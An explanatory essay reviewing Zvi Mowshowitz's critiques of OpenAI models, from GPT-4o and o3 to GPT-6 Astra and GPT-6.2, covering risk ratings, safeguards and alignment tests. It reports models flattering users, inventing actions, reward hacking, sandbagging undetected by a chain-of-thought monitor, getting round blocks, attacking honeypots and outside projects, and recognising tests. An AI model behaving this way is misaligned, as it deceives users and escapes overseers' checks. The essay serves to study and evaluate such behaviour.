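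| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking, August 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

Mowshowitz wrote that he could not argue with the Critical rating, but he did not accept every score behind it. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. He laughed at the idea that Astra had earned this honestly. OpenAI also believed that some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, inflating the score. In one case, Astra failed on the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different past flaw.

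To get round this, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI reported that Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. Mowshowitz gave this more weight because a model can't have memorised an unpublished flaw.

The outside evidence came from Irregular. On its FrontierCyber benchmark, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On a test of longer operations, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

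That last result matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets. Irregular's scores show a large improvement over Sol but would not justify the rating by themselves. The main support for the rating comes from OpenAI's own supervised assessments, in which Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system while the experts watching were not allowed to give it ideas. Mowshowitz mentioned Irregular's limits and accepted the rating anyway. Accepting it is reasonable, because a few real successes show that a capability exists even if many other attempts fail.

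### Biology and self-improvement

It is harder to show that Astra falls short of a threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests OpenAI uses for this.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but one of those results depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra often refuses to answer questions about dangerous biology. Scoring those refusals as wrong would understate its knowledge, so OpenAI counts them as correct. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%.

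OpenAI warned that some large jumps in these scores came mostly from Astra refusing more often, and Mowshowitz repeated the warning. The adjustment makes sense for a safety decision because it assumes Astra could have answered every question it refused. Mowshowitz had asked for this sort of upper bound in his o1 review, though the adjustment covers only one source of error. It also makes the scores a poor guide to whether Astra knows more biology than Sol.

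To reach Critical, a model would have to help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI replaced two of its older tests and now uses four. Astra reached none of the thresholds. On the one test OpenAI kept, which involves protein design, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called its thresholds for the new tests preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

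Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had clearly ruled out Critical, though he said he lacked the expertise to judge the tests or their thresholds. The results lowered his estimate of Astra's capabilities, because he regards the tests as mostly capability benchmarks and would have expected larger gains if Astra were a huge leap in every field. Results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, partly support him. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, but did about as well as Sol on a third and worse on a fourth.

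On AI self-improvement, Mowshowitz found that every score had risen substantially but none was extraordinary. He complained that he couldn't tell what the scores meant or what result would have required OpenAI to act. The card largely supports his complaint. In its main example, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but did not give the threshold in the text.

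The section gives some guidance. OpenAI explained that Astra could still solve only some of the difficult bugs, and that a test of speeding up the training of a small language model could not show whether Astra could run a full-scale training project. OpenAI also gave the best human score on that test, 72%. These details help a reader understand individual results, but not how OpenAI combined five tests into a single rating.

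### Do the safeguards match the ratings?

The Critical rating required safeguards inside OpenAI as well as for the public. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of Astra, tightened the isolation of its test systems, and monitored all internal use of the model with tools. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For outside customers, it added a similar monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can step in when it detects severe misbehaviour.

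Mowshowitz approved of the monitoring, particularly its use inside the company. He expected it to work less well on Astra than it would have on Sol, because OpenAI had found Astra better at hiding its reasoning. He concluded that a determined user would manage to jailbreak Astra, but added that the real defence was the monitors catching that user. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests with those outer defences switched off, so the scores cover only the model, not the whole system. He was not reassured when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the government had taken part in testing and requested no changes. He suspected that the officials relied on impressions and on what people they trusted told them, though he offered no evidence for this.

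When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in November, Mowshowitz gave the company "kudos" for admitting this when it could have avoided the question. He also credited it with plainly reporting that jailbreak resistance had worsened during development, a decline that led the company to adjust what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the extra monitoring and alignment checks. He wrote that they were "not nothing", but he did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI described its safeguards as its strongest yet, which does not show that they are strong enough for this model. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring in particular to have little value where it matters, either already or soon. He thought monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but it seemed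 to him that OpenAI had no plan to fix the problem.

The same worry affected how he read the biology results. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical. He doubted that GPT-6.2 deserved Critical, as he had with GPT-6 Astra, but he was less sure this time, partly because a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In September, OpenAI had reported an experiment in which it told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose, whereas the same monitor had caught Sol nearly every time. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that any model has sandbagged unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch one that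 did.

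## What do the reviews say about whether the models are honest and aligned?

A model's dangerous abilities would matter less if it reliably did what people wanted and told them the truth about what it had done. In the spring of 2025, one OpenAI model flattered its users and another made things up, which gave Mowshowitz reason to doubt that the company's training was making its models reliable and honest. His explanation of these failures already contains much of the case he made against GPT-6 Astra the following year.

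### GPT-4o: an update that flattered everyone

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, said he received at least ten times as many emailed "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" as usual during the episode, though he called this purely anecdotal.

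OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found the post relatively thin, and Mowshowitz called it "paper thin".

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said the April update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

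OpenAI also said it had released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' feedback, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the detail and called the failure a "five-alarm fire". OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so he thought it was inexcusable not to test for it. He wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec that a model could plausibly get wrong. He also wanted the expert testers to have a veto, so that if a model felt wrong to them, OpenAI would have to find out why before releasing it.

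His criticism of the missing test is hard to dispute, because OpenAI admitted the gap and promised to fill it. He was less accurate when he wrote that OpenAI had ignored experts who noticed the problem and raised the alarm. By OpenAI's account, none of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. That makes the decision to release the model easier to understand, but it also shows that an informal check gives little protection when testers don't have to explain why they feel uneasy.

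OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, which was close to the veto Mowshowitz wanted. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward, and he considered that use the underlying problem. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, objected more strongly. He argued that a model rewarded for pleasing users will learn to manipulate them, whereas one that learns to exploit a reward for solving mathematics problems will only produce some bad mathematics.

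### o3: inventing things that could not have happened

When Mowshowitz wrote *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, he still loved o3 and used it for most of his questions, but the fabrications he had noted in his review had turned out to be a bigger problem than he had realised.

His evidence was a collection of reports from users. Peter Wildeford caught o3 inventing clearly false facts three times in about ten hours of use. In one case, o3 drafted an email saying he had done something he had never even discussed doing. Albert Didriksen asked o3 about his chances as an alternate for a Fulbright scholarship. It estimated about one-third, and when he asked where that figure came from, it cited private chats and in-person conversations. When the researcher known as Davidad was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 made up a café and told him it had made several phone calls, in eight seconds, to confirm details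 about it.

Mowshowitz thought o3 did not lie to him, and credited his custom instructions and prompting style. Just after he published, o3 invented facts about summer camps.

These reports show that o3 fabricated things in ordinary use, but not how often, because people rarely report correct answers. Wildeford's count is the closest to a rate, but it comes from one person over a few days. Stephen McAleer of OpenAI did not dispute the complaints and replied that the company was working on the problem.

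Mowshowitz blamed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. A model trained to complete tasks can sometimes score as well with a convincing false report as with real work. Davidad thought o3's training environments had been full of bugs that rewarded cheating, and Mowshowitz added that more capable models would get better at finding such bugs. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI had not published enough about o3's training to confirm them.

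He also saw an advantage in how absurd the lies were. Nobody could believe in the eight-second phone calls, so people noticed the problem while the model was still too weak to do much damage. He feared that if developers penalised each kind of cheating they caught, the model might learn to cheat only where they would not catch it. They would then be "sitting on a time bomb" while thinking they had solved the problem.

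### GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI measured

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on the company's community forum, called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed only that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that Astra was better aligned than Sol for everyday work, but he rejected the forum post's broader claim.

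Mowshowitz separates mundane alignment, which is whether a model does what users want in everyday work, from whether the model would stay safe if it were far more capable. A model could do well at mundane alignment because it has good values, or because it has learned which behaviour people will notice and punish. OpenAI's tests could support a claim about alignment in general only if they distinguished between these explanations.

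Several of the tests gave the model an opportunity to break a rule. One tested whether the model would try to get around a block after a second model, Auto-review, had stopped an action in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mowshowitz reports that Sol did so 5.3% of the time, usually by trying much the same command again, and that Astra never did.

Another test followed an incident earlier that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. For the test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer as bait (a honeypot) in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's figure for how often Sol took the bait is 56% in *Path to Astra* (published on 1 September), 48% in the launch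 announcement (*GPT-6 Astra*), and 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort in the system card. The figure for Astra is zero in all three documents.

OpenAI also simulated what would happen if its own staff used Astra. It took 54,218 past Codex tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each continue it while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour. It gave high-severity flags to actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 of these flags and Sol received 73.

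| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an Auto-review refusal | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Attacking the honeypot (system card) | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Getting round a warning, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks, with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
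| High-severity flags in simulated internal use | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

### Why zero worried him

The first three results in the table alarmed Mowshowitz more than they reassured him. Earlier models misbehaved even when they were almost certain to be caught, and he had valued this because it let people study the problem. A model that suddenly stops misbehaving in exactly those situations may have become better aligned, but he thought it more likely that Astra recognised the tests, that OpenAI had trained it out of a few particular behaviours, or both.

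Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In the simulated Codex tasks, this awareness appeared in Astra's chain of thought 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's, so the true difference could be larger.

OpenAI had two answers to this. When it left out every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer high-severity flags. It also showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and Sol picked the real one only about 57% of the time. Mowshowitz replied that the second result showed that Sol could not tell them apart, which was little evidence of whether Astra could. He still counted the simulation as probable progress, because the tasks looked like ordinary work and the flags fell by about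 half instead of disappearing.

The honeypot is harder to interpret. Sol reasoned about how it was being graded or tested in 97.6% of its runs and still took the bait about half the time, so recognising a test is not enough to make a model behave. Mowshowitz's theory requires that Astra also cared about getting caught. OpenAI reported that when Astra reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, and less so the bait, which fits his theory less well.

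Outside tests complicate both accounts. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing false identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, this happened in two of 500 runs. Mowshowitz concluded that Astra did not seem very aligned. That is a fair response to the claim that it is the "most aligned model in the world", but Astra often remarked that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be harmed, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. The result also shows that Astra doesn't always behave well when it suspects a test.

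Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Would any number have satisfied him?

When Mowshowitz made his argument on Twitter, Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have called any result worse. Mowshowitz answered that he would have welcomed a drop of up to somewhere between 50% and 75% in the rate of attacks, but that a larger drop would have made him more suspicious.

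An example with invented numbers shows that this position can be consistent. Suppose Astra is either better aligned than Sol or just better at recognising tests, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. The middle columns give the probabilities of each result.

| Change in the rate of attacks | Probability if aligned | Probability if test-aware | Belief in alignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
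| No change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Halved | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
| Zero | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

For a result of zero, the updated probability is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one-third. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the possible results cannot all lower the same belief. Here a halving would have raised it, and the average of the three updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original one-half. King's charge is therefore wrong if these numbers are roughly right.

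Those probabilities may be wrong. A model with no wish to attack anything would score zero on the honeypot, and OpenAI says it expects that of a well-aligned model. If the aligned model's probabilities for halving and zero were 0.3 and 0.6 instead, a result of zero would not change the odds. Apollo takes a similar view of its own tests. Mowshowitz's reading assumes that OpenAI was unlikely to get within a couple of months from Sol to a model that always scores zero, so real progress would probably have been partial.

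King's objection also has some force because Mowshowitz gave his range after seeing the results. In the simulated Codex tasks, flags for deception fell to about a fifth of Sol's level, and he attributed the extra drop to Astra not getting caught. Flags for searching for credentials rose, and he counted that against Astra too. But he had warned more than a year earlier, in his post on o3, that penalising cheating could make it seem to disappear, so he did not invent the general worry to explain away Astra's scores, even if he invented the numbers for that purpose.

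Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, disputed the suggestion that the training was narrow. Chen said the improvements came from general techniques OpenAI had been developing long before the Hugging Face incident, and that the honeypot was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning. Chen admitted that OpenAI should have explained this better in the system card.

On 9 September OpenAI revised the card. It said it had not built training environments to target the honeypot test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It added that it had created the Auto-review test after Astra finished training, and warned that finding no failures in a test "does not establish" that a model will behave everywhere. It also made clearer that it was measuring only the awareness Astra put into words, a distinction Mowshowitz had asked for.

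These replies make it much less likely that OpenAI simply trained Astra to pass the honeypot. They are a weaker answer to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length. Greenblatt argued that penalising cheating wherever a developer finds it could teach a model a broad habit of avoiding detection, which would carry over to new tests just as good values would. He wanted outsiders to examine the training methods. He guessed that Astra was more aligned than Sol, but that OpenAI's models had been getting less aligned over the longer term.

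### What he conceded, and the verdict on GPT-6.2

Mowshowitz thought Astra's mundane alignment was much better than Sol's, and he was not nervous about using Astra in some ways that had made him nervous with Sol. He disagreed with Celia Ford, who wrote in the publication Transformer that releasing Astra was irresponsible, but he did call OpenAI's description of the model's alignment irresponsible.

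Mowshowitz overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI could not possibly know whether Astra was more aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, even by OpenAI's own measure, because it could not have run the tests on Fable. *GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on an internal OpenAI test of safety in computer use, where Astra had bad outcomes 2.4% of the time and Fable 9.5%. But OpenAI designed the test and gives no Claude results for the honeypot or for getting round rules, so the comparison supports a claim about safety in computer use but not about alignment in general.

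Some people at OpenAI also made more cautious claims than the launch slogan did. Marcus Williams called Astra significantly better aligned than Sol but agreed that beating Sol was "a very low bar". The employee roon accepted that the company's metrics were not a full solution to alignment and would at some point suddenly stop working.

In November, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 "pretty misaligned". He dismissed its SemiAnalysis alignment score of 37.6%, which is far from perfect but well above the previous best model's 9.3%. The score is evidence about mundane alignment, for which he had credited the previous Astra, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were more capable and expected nobody to check.
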